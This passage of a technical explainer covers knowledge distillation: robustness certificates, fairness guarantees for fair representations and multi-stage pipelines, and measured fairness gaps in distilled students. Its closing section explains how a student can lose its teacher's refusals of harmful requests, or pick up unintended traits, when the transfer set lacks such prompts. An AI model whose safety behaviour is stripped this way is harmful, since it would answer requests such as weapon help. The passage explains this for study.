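| AD-CERT | Yes | 79.2% | 65.1% |

As with CC-Dist, training without a teacher achieves most of the certified accuracy. The AD-CERT teachers also had almost no certified accuracy themselves, although this is based on only ten images per teacher, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds.

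In the paper's experiments, which used the same code and teacher for both distillation methods, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.2% and CC-Dist reached 59.8%. This gap probably overstates the difference, since De Palma obtained 64.6% from CC-Dist with a teacher chosen for that method. More tuning might also narrow the gap, according to the paper. The gap was smaller at 8/255, where AD-CERT averaged 35.8% and CC-Dist averaged 34.7% over three runs each.

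At that larger radius, a different architecture helps more than a teacher. SortNet, a network built so that its outputs can't change faster than its inputs, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255 without distillation. De Palma suggests that such networks might also benefit from a robust teacher but doesn't test this.

### Comparing and using the certificates

CRT certificates limit the Euclidean size of a perturbation, while the certificates for CC-Dist and AD-CERT limit the change to each pixel. To compare them, a developer can convert one limit to the other. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers by at most 2/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most

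(2/255) · √3072 ≈ 0.43

A Euclidean radius of 0.5 therefore covers every such change. The second student in the CRT chain of three had a certified accuracy of 60.0% at radius 0.5, so its certified accuracy at 2/255 per pixel is also at least 60.0%, not far below the 65.1% for AD-CERT. In the other direction, a certificate for 2/255 per pixel guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.008, because an adversary could put the whole change into a single number.

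A CC-Dist student makes a prediction in one run, whereas a CRT student needs many noisy runs, but certifying the CC-Dist student is slow. De Palma estimates that verifying it on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 30 hours, or 11 seconds per image, compared with 20 hours for the network trained without a teacher. For a reduced-size version of ImageNet with 50,000 test images, the estimate is 14 days.

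That is too slow for a system that has to certify each input before acting on it. If the developer verifies only the test set, a certified accuracy of 64.4% estimates how often certification would succeed on similar images.

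## What a fair teacher implies about its student

A fair teacher gives only a limited fairness guarantee for a student that reads the original loan application or medical record. The strength of that guarantee depends on how often the two models disagree in each group. A full guarantee is possible for a later model that sees only the earlier model's output.

### A later model that sees only a fair output

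Let Z be the earlier model's output for a person and A the person's group. Suppose Z is independent of A, meaning that each possible output is equally common in every group. A later model g receives Z and nothing else about the person. It may make random choices, as long as they don't depend on the person either. Its rate of positive predictions in group a is

Pr[g(Z) = 1 | A = a] = Σ_z Pr[Z = z | A = a] · Pr[g(z) = 1]

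The first factor is the same in every group by assumption, and the second doesn't involve the group. So the sum is the same in every group, and g satisfies demographic parity even if its developer trained it to discriminate.

For equalized odds, the same argument works among people with the same true outcome y:

Pr[g(Z) = 1 | A = a, Y = y] = Σ_z Pr[Z = z | A = a, Y = y] · Pr[g(z) = 1]

Z now has to be independent of the group both among people who would repay a loan and among people who would not. The conclusion covers only loan repayment, so it doesn't extend to a later model that uses Z to predict insurance claims.

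Equal averages are not enough for either proof. Suppose a model scores everyone in group a at 0.5, half of group b at 0.2, and the other half at 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, but a later rule that accepts anyone scoring 0.6 or above would accept nobody in group a and half of group b.

### Certificates for fair representations

Z is rarely exactly independent of the group, so developers need a version of the result that tolerates slight dependence. This version is useful for fair representations, where one organisation runs each record through an encoder, a model that removes most information about the group, and shares only the encoder's output.

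Imagine an adversary who tries to guess a person's group from Z. The adversary's balanced accuracy is the average of the shares guessed correctly in each group, so blind guessing scores 0.5. Any later classifier can serve as such an adversary, by guessing group a for each "yes" and group b for each "no". If its approval rate is higher in group a, its balanced accuracy is

½ · (Pr[yes | a] + Pr[no | b]) = ½ · (1 + gap)

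where the gap is the difference in approval rates. If B is the balanced accuracy of the best possible adversary, it follows that

gap ≤ 2B − 1

for every later classifier. The difficulty is finding B, since nobody can be sure of having found the best adversary against the output of a neural network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid this by using an encoder that has only a few possible outputs. It is a decision tree that sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. The best adversary then simply guesses, in each cell, the group with the larger share of its members there. For example:

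| Cell | Share of group a | Share of group b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |

Here B = ½ · (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.55, so no later classifier can have a gap above 10 percentage points. A classifier that approves only cell 1 reaches that limit.

These shares are estimates from a sample, so FARE replaces them with confidence limits. It bounds the size of each group, then the mix of groups in each cell, then how common the cells are. Together these bounds give an upper limit S* on B, and the certificate is 2S* − 1, with an overall 5% chance of error. The certificate holds for any later classifier and any data distribution, provided the sample comes from the population in question.

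On Health, a set of medical records with age as the protected attribute, one FARE encoder had a certificate limiting the gap between age groups to 39.1 points. A classifier trained on its output had a gap of 26.2 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers on the same output, half of them to discriminate as much as possible, and all stayed below the limit. Still, this guarantee is weak, since it would allow approval rates of 70% for one group and 31% for another. On another Health task, a stricter encoder lowered the certified limit from 55 points to 12, but also lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 69.5%.

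In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the developer choose the maximum gap and the confidence level. Their method trains an encoder, trains an adversary against it and tests the adversary on held-out data. It returns the encoder only if the upper confidence limit on the gap is no larger than the chosen maximum. They found that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the gap the developer wanted. But their guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, which a trained network only approximates, so FARE's looser certificate is safer against someone determined to discriminate.

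A developer can use either method in distillation by keeping the encoder in the deployed system and giving the student only the encoder's output. The certificate then covers the student regardless of its teacher. A FARE encoder is a decision tree, so it adds little computation when the student runs.

### Limits of fair representations

These certificates hold only for the population that supplied the data. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity on every population unless the model that uses it gives everyone the same answer. If a model approves some people and rejects others, there is always a population in which it approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

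If the classifier that approves only cell 1 moves to a new bank branch, where 70% of group a's applicants and 20% of group b's fall into that cell, its parity gap becomes 50 points, even though it was certified for 10. The gap grows because the mix of applicants within the groups has changed. A change in the groups' relative sizes would not affect it, because parity compares approval rates calculated within each group.

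Parity also limits accuracy when the groups have different base rates (shares of people with the positive outcome). In the earlier loan example, 60% of group a and 30% of group b would repay. A model that approves the same share r of both groups must be wrong about at least |0.6 − r| of group a and |0.3 − r| of group b, so its two error rates add up to at least 30%. According to *Fair Representation* (2021), a representation can satisfy seven notions of group fairness exactly, but only when the base rates are equal.

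The encoder's designer needs to know the task to guarantee equalized odds. Lechner and colleagues show that no representation can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks and also allow accurate predictions on both, unless each task has equal base rates in the two groups. A developer who distils several students for different purposes therefore can't rely on one equalized-odds encoder for all of them.

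### A student that reads the original input

The proof above doesn't cover an ordinary student, whose fairness depends on how closely it imitates its teacher. Let d_a be the share of group a on which the student and teacher give different answers, and d_b the same for group b. Where they agree, they approve the same people. Their approval rates in group a can therefore differ by at most d_a, and those in group b by at most d_b. This gives

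student's gap ≤ teacher's gap + d_a + d_b

A small overall disagreement rate can hide a large one in a small group. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, of whom 500 are in group b, and the teacher approves half of each group. The student agrees with the teacher on everyone except 200 people in group b, whom the teacher approved and the student rejects. The two models agree on 98% of applicants but disagree on 40% of group b. The student approves 50% of group a and 10% of group b, so the gap in approval rates has grown from 0 to 40 percentage points.

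If the student disagrees with its teacher on a fraction d of applicants, and the smaller group makes up a fraction π of them, the gap can grow by up to d/π. When π is 5%, d must be at most 0.25% to guarantee that the gap grows by no more than 5 points.

The gap often grows by less, because disagreements can offset each other. The student in the earlier credit-score example disagreed with its teacher on 5% of group a and 25% of group b, which allows a gap of 30 points. All the disagreements were extra rejections, so approval rates fell in both groups and the gap was only 20 points.

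For equalized odds, the same bound applies separately to people who would repay and people who would not. These subgroups are smaller, so fewer disagreements can change their approval rates by the same amount. If 150 of the 500 people in group b would repay, the student could lower their approval rate by 50 percentage points by rejecting 75 of them whom the teacher approved, which is a disagreement rate of 0.75% over all applicants.

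If the developer knows each applicant's group, measuring the student's approval rates directly is simpler. The disagreement bound is more useful when the new data lack group labels, since calculating d/π requires only the overall disagreement rate and the smaller group's share. The bound can also reduce the amount of data needed when the teacher's gap is already known precisely. With 1,000 people from a group, the standard error of a 2% disagreement rate is 0.4 points, compared with 1.6 points for a 50% approval rate.

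Either measurement should use people who were not in the training data. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) proves that a parity gap measured on the training data reliably reflects the gap in the population only if the model's adaptation to that data is limited and no group is too small.

Lina and Silva (2026), in *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks*, prove a related bound that uses the distillation loss. They use a fair teacher to modify the training data so that simpler models trained on it become fairer. If κ_a and κ_b are the average KL divergences between teacher and student in each group, their limit on the change in the gap includes the terms

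√(κ_a / 2) + √(κ_b / 2)

It also has terms for how far the models' predictions fall short of the best possible ones. With a divergence of just 0.02 in each group, the two divergence terms alone allow the gap to change by 20 points.

This kind of bound limits the change in average probabilities but doesn't cover decisions made by rounding each person's probability. If the teacher gives everyone in group b a probability of 0.51 and the student gives them 0.49, the divergence is only 0.0008. But with a threshold of 0.5, the teacher approves the whole group and the student rejects it.

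### How rounding destroys calibration

Rounding can also remove a fairness property even when teacher and student fully agree. A model is calibrated within groups if, in each group, a share s of the people who receive a score s have the positive outcome. For example, 70% of the applicants in each group with a score of 0.7 must go on to repay.

Suppose 60% of group a and 90% of group b would repay a loan, and a model gives everyone in group a a score of 0.6 and everyone in group b 0.9. The model is calibrated in both groups, so a given score implies the same repayment rate whichever group a person is in. If a later stage rounds the scores to "yes" or "no", everyone gets a "yes", but that "yes" implies a different repayment rate in each group. Its precision, or the share of approved people who repay, is 60% in group a and 90% in group b.

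*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) uses this case to show that calibrated scores can't always be turned into decisions with equal precision across groups. For any calibrated model, the precision in a group is the average score of the people it approves there. In this example, that average is always 0.6 in group a and 0.9 in group b, even if the decision rule treats the groups differently or makes random choices. The rule can avoid unequal precision only by approving nobody in one of the groups.

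When both groups receive the same range of scores, a developer can equalise precision by setting a separate threshold for each group. A shared threshold usually fails. Suppose everyone above it scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and the share scoring 0.9 is half in group a and three quarters in group b. The precision is then 75% in group a and 82.5% in group b. Raising the threshold so that only people who score 0.9 pass would give 90% in both groups, but the model would approve far fewer people.

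If the scores are independent of the group, rounding them preserves demographic parity, because rounding can't add information about the group. Rounding can still break calibration, which depends on the scores' numerical values.

In the example with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, a student trained on hard labels gets a "yes" for every applicant and learns to give everyone a probability near 1. That is about 40 percentage points too high in group a and 10 in group b. Soft labels keep the original scores, but a student trained on them is calibrated only if it closely reproduces those scores on new applicants.

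### A hiring process with two fair stages

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) studies systems in which several models judge the same person one after another, for example when a company first decides whom to interview and then whom to hire. It uses equal opportunity, the part of equalized odds that requires equal true-positive rates.

Suppose each of two groups has 100 applicants who would do the job well. The first stage selects people with good résumés, and the second selects people who would do the job well. Among those good workers, the results are:

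| Good workers | Group a | Group b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 100 | 100 |
| Had a good résumé | 75 | 50 |
| Got an interview | 60 | 40 |
| Got the job | 30 | 20 |

The first stage interviews 80% of the people with good résumés in each group, and the second hires half of the good workers it interviews in each group. Each stage satisfies equal opportunity by its own standard. But the whole process hires 30% of the good workers in group a and only 20% in group b, perhaps because fewer people in group b had help with their résumés.

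Bower and colleagues prove that fairness does carry through under three conditions:

- The first stage is fair among people who would do the job well, whatever their résumés look like.
- The second stage is fair among the good workers who reach it.
- Nobody gets the job without passing the first stage.

The stages' relative success rates then multiply. If good workers in group b are (1 + ε) times as likely as good workers in group a to succeed at the first stage and (1 + δ) times as likely at the second, they are (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times as likely to succeed overall. In the table, these factors are 2/3 and 1, so the overall factor is 2/3 and the process breaks the first condition.

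The company could compensate by hiring 75% of the good workers it interviews from group b, which would give 30 hires from each group. This works only if enough of them reach the second stage. If the first stage had let through just ten, the company could hire them all and still have only a third as many as from group a. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar bottleneck in job recommendation, where a fast first model cuts millions of jobs to a few hundred or thousand before other models rank them. The ranking models can't restore a suitable job that the first one dropped.

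A developer can find where a gap arises by measuring each stage as well as the final result. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) does this for a hiring process run by language-model agents. It measures the gap in first-stage pass rates and the gap in later success among those who passed. In the table, the first-stage gap is 20 points and the later gap is zero, so the company should change its résumé screen.

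### Repeated, competing and team decisions

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) studies other ways of combining decisions. It mostly uses individual fairness, which requires that two people's chances differ by no more than the distance between those people on a scale of relevant differences. Suppose two students' chances of getting into college may differ by at most 10 percentage points, and both apply to the same two colleges. If each college admits the first student with a probability of 20% and the second with a probability of 10%, their chances of getting at least one place are 36% and 19%. These differ by 17 points, even though each college was fair.

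If the probabilities are 60% and 50% instead, the chances of at least one place are 84% and 75%, and the difference shrinks to 9 points. Dwork and Ilvento prove more generally that if a system is already fair and gives everyone at least a 50% chance, adding another fair decision that also gives everyone at least 50% keeps it fair.

Repeating a decision can also break group fairness. Suppose everyone in one group has a 75% chance of success, while half of another group has a 50% chance and the other half has a 100% chance. Both groups average 75% on one try, but after two tries, 93.75% of the first group and 87.5% of the second have succeeded at least once.

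Competition between decisions causes a different problem. Suppose an employer bids to show a job advert to half of all qualified people, regardless of whether they have children. A seller of household goods bids for 80% of new parents and 20% of everyone else, and always outbids the employer. The job advert then reaches 10% of qualified new parents and 40% of other qualified people. Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing one advertiser at random before any bids and running only that advertiser's decision rule. With a fair coin, the job advert reaches 25% of both groups, but the platform shows fewer adverts in total.

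*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that even two fair stages can be arbitrarily unfair in combination when the second depends on who else passed the first. Suppose a company divides its candidates into fixed teams and hires one team at random, so everyone has the same chance of being hired. If that is the team it favours, it then promotes every member; otherwise it promotes nobody. Each stage treats everyone it compares equally, but a candidate on the favoured team is certain of promotion once hired, while an equally able candidate on another team has no chance.

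If promotions ignore the rest of the team, a fair hiring stage is enough. Otherwise, it is enough for similar candidates to have similar chances of joining similar teams. One way to achieve this is to toss a biased coin for each candidate, with similar biases for similar candidates, and draw the team at random from those who win. This method works for promotion rules whose results barely change when a similar person replaces one team member.

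### Applying these results to training stages

The disagreement bound applies to a chain of students if the terms from each step are added. If a teacher with no gap starts a chain of three students, and each disagrees with its predecessor on 2% of each group, the third student's gap can be as large as 12 points. The factors in Bower and colleagues' formula don't describe such a chain, because every stage of a hiring process judges the same applicant, whereas a student usually decides alone.

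The results on sequences do apply to filters on training data, such as the cut-off of 75 that NVIDIA used for Gemma's translations. Suppose a quality filter keeps 80% of the texts in one dialect and 60% in another, and a second filter keeps the same shares of what remains. The final dataset retains 64% of the first dialect's original texts and 36% of the second's. These shares determine the make-up of the student's training data, but there is no formula for calculating the student's error rates for speakers of each dialect from that make-up.

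They also apply when several models stay in use, such as when a student decides the easy cases and passes the rest to its teacher. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes from Dwork and Ilvento's work that developers must analyse such a system as a whole.

Developers may not have to correct every part of a system to make its output fair. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) changes only the reranker, the component that reorders documents before a language model uses them, and argues that this can be enough to make the final output fair. Likewise, if the last student in a training pipeline makes decisions alone, the developer can impose the fairness constraint on that student, using data from the population it will serve, without a guarantee from any teacher.

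## Measuring fairness after distillation

The disagreement rates between a student and its teacher limit how much the student's gap between groups can exceed the teacher's. In most experiments, the student's gaps end up near its teacher's, though often slightly wider on equalized odds. Whether researchers call this an improvement depends largely on their baseline, which may be the teacher or a model of the same size trained without one.

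### Changes in accuracy by class

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, began with image sets with about the same number of pictures in each class. For each setting, they trained five teachers and five students from different random starts. They divided each model's accuracy on each class by its overall accuracy, then tested whether this ratio differed between two kinds of model. The table gives their results for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with a ResNet50 teacher and a ResNet18 student.

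| Temperature | Student's accuracy | Classes that differ from a same-size model without a teacher | Classes that differ from the teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 68.9% | 77 | 314 |
| 5 | 69.9% | 190 | 218 |
| 10 | 70.8% | 408 | 86 |
| 40 | 69.0% | 223 | 238 |

The paper's headline figure, that distillation significantly affects up to 41% of classes, is the 408 in this table. It doesn't mean that distillation harmed those classes. As the temperature rose to 10, the student's strengths and weaknesses became less like those it would have developed alone and more like the teacher's. Each class had its own test at the 5% level, so about 50 of 1,000 would show a significant difference by chance. The 86 classes that still differed from the teacher are not far above that.

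### Temperature and group gaps

These image sets have no demographic groups, so Mohammadshahi and Ioannou used three other datasets to measure fairness. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, the models predicted whether a person was smiling, and the groups were "young" and "not young". On Trifeature, a set of artificial images, they predicted an object's shape, and the groups were colours. On HateXplain, they predicted whether a social media post was toxic. Its groups depend on whether a post refers to gender or race, so the gaps measure how differently the models treat topics rather than authors.

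Each cell below gives the demographic parity gap and then the equalized-odds gap, in percentage points. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

| Model | CelebA, age | Trifeature, colour | HateXplain, gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 9.41 / 4.69 | 3.64 / 0.00 | 1.10 / 1.63 |
| Same-size model without a teacher | 10.60 / 6.11 | 4.12 / 2.81 | 2.87 / 4.79 |
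| Student, T = 1 | 9.97 / 6.02 | 3.75 / 1.67 | 2.74 / 4.35 |
| Student, T = 9 | 9.01 / 5.14 | 3.22 / 1.08 | 0.76 / 1.28 |
| Student, T = 40 | 10.12 / 6.05 | 3.86 / 1.85 | – |

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou suggest that the teacher's knowledge helps the student pay more attention to demographic attributes, though they don't test this. A simpler explanation is that the teacher was fairer than the small model in every case, and a higher temperature made the student imitate it more closely. The benefit starts to shrink at T = 20 and is nearly gone on CelebA by T = 40, because the soft labels become almost uniform. At T = 40, the cat picture from the first section, with logits of 6, 4 and 0, would get probabilities of 35.6%, 33.8% and 30.6%.

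Imitation can't explain why some students had smaller gaps than their teachers. On Trifeature, the teacher classified every test image correctly, so its parity gap of 3.64 points is the gap in the true labels. The student could have a smaller gap only by misclassifying images, and at T = 9 it misclassified about 7% of them. On equalized odds, which takes the true labels into account, the HateXplain student was the only one in these results that had a smaller gap than its teacher, and only for gender. For race, its gap at T = 9 was 2.99 points, compared with the teacher's 1.13.

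### Evidence that students become more biased

In *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022) concluded that distillation can make language models less fair. They fine-tuned three copies of the 12-layer BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then distilled these teachers into students with between 1 and 12 layers.

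One bias test pairs a sentence about a physician buying a car with one about a woman buying a car. Neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, so a model that answers anything but "neutral" is probably relying on a stereotype. Other tests measure, for example, whether a model's internal representations place words for women closer to art than to science.

Students with 6 to 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers, and on most tests the bias was highest at four layers. Smaller students were mostly less biased, but their accuracy also dropped more sharply. The scores were noisy and differed widely even among the three teachers.

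Hessenthaler and colleagues suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on biases in their training data. This doesn't explain the result for 12-layer students, which were as large as their teachers. Those students started from random weights instead of BERT's pretrained ones, and this may have mattered more than capacity. In a separate experiment, the choice of which teacher layers to copy had a large effect on both accuracy and bias.

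*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) studies teacher models trained to avoid shortcuts, such as assuming that two sentences agree because they share many words. It covers eight debiasing methods and language and image models of several sizes. The harder test sets contain cases where the shortcut fails or, for images, the subgroup on which the model does worst.

The students averaged 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary test data and 7.3 points below on the harder data. They scored higher than same-size models trained without a teacher on the ordinary data, but about the same on the harder data. A larger teacher didn't reliably help. In one case, it widened the gap between the smallest student's scores on ordinary and harder data from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Debiasing transferred best when teacher and student were close in size.

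### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which models the students were compared with. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found the clearest gains over same-size models trained without a teacher, while Hessenthaler and colleagues compared students only with their teachers. Compared with their teachers, most of Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's students were also worse on equalized odds.

*Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses the same architecture for teacher and student, so the teacher also serves as a baseline of the student's size trained without a teacher. On CelebA, with "attractive" as the label and gender as the group, the equalized-odds gap was 21.8 points for the teacher and 22.5 for the student after ordinary distillation. Distillation did not make the student fairer than the baseline, as one would expect when the teacher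 is no fairer than a model of the student's size.

The metric matters too. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, distilled large models for medical tables into decision trees and small neural networks. They measured fairness on eight datasets. These are the average gaps for one teacher, TabPFNv2.6:

| Model | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
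| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 14.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Decision-tree student | 13.1 points | 12.5 points |
| Neural-network student | 10.8 points | 16.2 points |

The neural network was the fairest by parity and the least fair by equalized odds. It was also much less accurate, with an average AUC of 0.78 on a larger group of datasets, compared with 0.87 for the teacher and 0.86 for the trees. A weak model can flag similar shares of two groups while missing more of the sick patients in one of them.

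Ratios of error rates can also make a student look fairer than its teacher. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled speech recognisers with their teachers in 27 settings. The ratio of the worst-served group's word error rate to the best-served group's fell in 21 settings, but the overall error rate rose in all 27. If a teacher's error rates are 5% and 10% and its student's are 8% and 14%, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.75, but both groups are worse off and the difference between them grows from 5 points to 6.

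The task matters when comparing these studies because they measure different things. A language model can associate nursing with women and still classify posts about men and women equally well, so a result on stereotypes doesn't predict a result on equalized odds.

Balancing the transfer set by class doesn't always even out a student's errors. *FERD* (2025) examined five methods that distil a teacher using equal numbers of synthetic images for each class. The students still tended to do best and worst on the same classes as their teachers.

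### Fair feature distillation

Jung and colleagues designed a method for replacing an unfair teacher with a fairer student. It assumes that the teacher has learned some features that are useful for every group, such as the shape of a face, along with others that depend on the group, such as skin colour. The student should learn only the former:

1. Draw a batch with equal numbers from every combination of class and group.
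2. For each class, collect the teacher's features for people from all groups together.
3. For the same class, collect the student's features separately for each group.
4. Penalise the distance between each of the student's group distributions and the teacher's pooled distribution, and add this penalty to the ordinary classification loss.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions of the features and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If D is this distance, t_y the teacher's pooled distribution for class y and s_a,y the student's for group a, the penalty is

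Σ_y Σ_a D²(t_y, s_a,y)

Pulling every group towards the same target also pulls the groups towards each other. Jung and colleagues prove that, for each class and k groups,

Σ_a D²(t_y, s_a,y) ≥ (1/2k) · Σ_a Σ_b D²(s_a,y, s_b,y)

For example, suppose each distribution is a single number, with the teacher at 3 and the student's two groups at 2 and 5. The left side is 1 + 4 = 5, and the right side is (9 + 9)/4 = 4.5. If the penalty reaches zero on the whole population, the student's features are independent of the group within each class, and equalized odds follows by the previous section's argument about fair outputs. In practice, the penalty never quite reaches zero, and it is computed only on the training data.

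The next table gives accuracy and then the largest equalized-odds gap across classes, both in percent. CIFAR-10S is an artificial dataset in which some classes appear mostly in colour and others mostly in grey. On UTKFace, the model predicts a person's age range, with race as the group.

| Training method | CIFAR-10S | UTKFace | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 79.6 / 31.3 | 74.5 / 39.3 | 78.3 / 21.8 |
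| Ordinary distillation | 80.3 / 34.1 | 76.2 / 41.3 | 78.6 / 22.5 |
| Balanced batches, no teacher | 82.7 / 7.1 | 75.2 / 38.5 | 79.7 / 5.2 |
| Fairness penalty, no teacher | 82.5 / 6.2 | 72.4 / 35.0 | 79.8 / 3.0 |
| Fair feature distillation | 82.8 / 6.1 | 74.7 / 28.5 | 80.2 / 5.9 |

Balanced batches alone accounted for most of the improvement in fairness on CIFAR-10S and CelebA. The teacher clearly affected fairness only on UTKFace, where a gap of 28.5 points remained. On CIFAR-10S, the student's gap stayed almost the same even when Jung and colleagues made the teacher increasingly biased.

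### Putting the constraint in the student's loss

A newer method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds a fairness penalty to the student's loss. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) starts from a problem with an earlier penalty, which trains a model to give the same answer when only a person's sensitive attribute changes. Models trained with that penalty relied more than ordinary models on another, hidden attribute, which can leave them unfair to groups. The new method has the student learn from a teacher through distillation to reduce this reliance. It can also add the earlier penalty to keep the student's answers stable.

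A developer who wants demographic parity can penalise the gap directly. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives a penalty for ordinary training that also works in a distillation loss:

L = L_distillation + w · |p̄_a − p̄_b|

Here p̄_a and p̄_b are the student's average probabilities of a positive answer for groups a and b in the current batch. If they are 0.55 and 0.40 and w is 2, the penalty adds 0.30 to the loss. For equalized odds, the developer computes the same difference separately among people with positive and negative true outcomes and adds the two differences.

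The penalty needs enough people from each group in every batch. A random batch of 64 has about three people from a group that makes up 5% of the data, so balanced batches help here too. Like the divergence bound in the previous section, the penalty limits the gap between groups in average probabilities but not in yes-or-no decisions.

A developer can choose w with the method in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026), which trains a model at each of several weights and keeps the smallest weight whose model satisfies the constraint.

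Two other methods change how much the student learns from each example:

- Fasth and Singh (2025), in *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits*, take predictions from the network's intermediate layers and use their uncertainty to give difficult examples more suitable weights in both the true-label and teacher terms.
- *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) adjusts how soft the teacher's labels are for each class, in order to even out the student's errors under attack. This is similar to setting a separate temperature for each class.

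A developer who publishes a synthetic dataset can't constrain the models others train on it. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) instead aligns the groups within each class when creating the data, which should reduce equalized-odds gaps in a wide range of models trained on it.

### Several generations of students

Cheng and colleagues tested a short chain in which each student taught a slightly smaller one. They compared this with two other remedies, namely better training data and starting the student from its teacher's weights:

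| Method | Points below the teacher, ordinary data | Points below the teacher, harder data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Better training data | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Chain of shrinking students | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 |

The chain therefore preserved more of the teacher's debiasing than a single large step did. The paper also reports that ordinary distillation changed the gap between the two kinds of data by 12.7 points, but the two drops could not produce a change that large even if added together.

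The gap between groups can widen when each generation treats the previous model's answers as the truth, a case this chain doesn't cover. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 2% of the creditworthy applicants in group a and 10% in group b. The next model trains on those decisions and wrongly rejects the same shares of the applicants labeled creditworthy, and so on. If no model corrects an earlier mistake, the fifth approves 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of group a's creditworthy applicants and 0.90⁵ ≈ 59% of group b's, so the gap grows from 8 percentage points to 31.

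A developer who scored each model against its predecessor's labels would measure a gap of 8 points every time. To detect that the true gap is growing, the developer would need true outcomes from outside the chain, such as whether people repaid their loans.

### How to check a student

The final check needs data from people whose data the developer did not use for training or tuning. For example, *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (2026) tested a fairness penalty on a model that estimates how attentive pupils are. The penalty cut the gender gap in average error from 0.02 to 0.005 on the validation data, but on new people the gap was larger with the penalty than without it.

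The developer should run the teacher and student on the same people and count, in each group, how many "yes" answers the student lost and gained. For equalized odds, the counts should be separate for each true outcome. With n people, the change in the approval rate and its standard error are

change = (gained − lost) / n

standard error = √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)²/n) / n

Suppose 150 people in group b would repay a loan. The teacher approves 120 of them, and the student rejects 12 of those but approves 3 others. The approval rate falls by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11 points. If the developer treated the two models' results as separate samples, the interval would run from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 3.5, and the drop could look like chance.

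Estimating the student's own true-positive rate takes more data. If the rate is about 80%, estimating it to within 5 points takes about 250 people with the positive outcome. If group b makes up 5% of applicants and 30% of the group would repay, finding 250 group b members who would repay takes a random sample of over 16,000 applicants. Oversampling group b would require far fewer.

Small groups can make a gap look large when there is none. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) audited a student on 2,000 people from the Adult census data. The equalized-odds gap by sex narrowed from 9.3 points to 8.0, but the gap by race widened from 43.1 to 49.0. The audit included racial groups with as few as 20 people. If five people in such a group have the positive outcome, one changed prediction moves its true-positive rate by 20 points, over three times the reported widening.

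When groups are small, the measured gap between the best and worst groups tends to overstate the true gap. If four groups all have a true-positive rate of 80%, and each has 25 people with the positive outcome, the measured gap will average about 16 points. Even if a group of 50 people shows no disagreements, the true disagreement rate could still be almost 6%.

Ginjala and colleagues' audit has several features worth copying. They included only accents with at least 50 recordings, resampled the data to get confidence intervals, compared models on the same recordings and corrected for testing many groups at once. But their tests treat each recording as independent, even though one dataset has 26,471 recordings from only 593 speakers. A developer should resample whole speakers, or whole patients if each has several records, because otherwise the intervals will probably be too narrow.

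Fairness has to be checked on the version that users will run, because compressing a model can widen the gap between groups. Removing half the weights of one large Whisper model raised the word error rate by 7.9 points for Black speakers and by 0.4 points for Asian speakers. If each correction takes five seconds, the difference in correction time between the two groups grew from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech.

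## Refusals and other trained safety behaviour

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, protect personal details and avoid stereotypes. No proof shows that a large language model will always behave this way, so the evidence is how often it does so in tests. A student can match its teacher on every task in the transfer set and still refuse harmful requests far less often. It can also pick up traits from the teacher that nobody meant to pass on, even when the training data show no sign of them.

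### Why refusals disappear

The distillation loss depends only on how the student answers the prompts in the transfer set. Suppose a teacher refuses 98% of harmful requests, but the developer asks it only mathematics and programming questions. The teacher answers them all, so its refusals never appear in the training data. A student that refuses every request for help with a weapon can then have the same loss as one that answers every such request.

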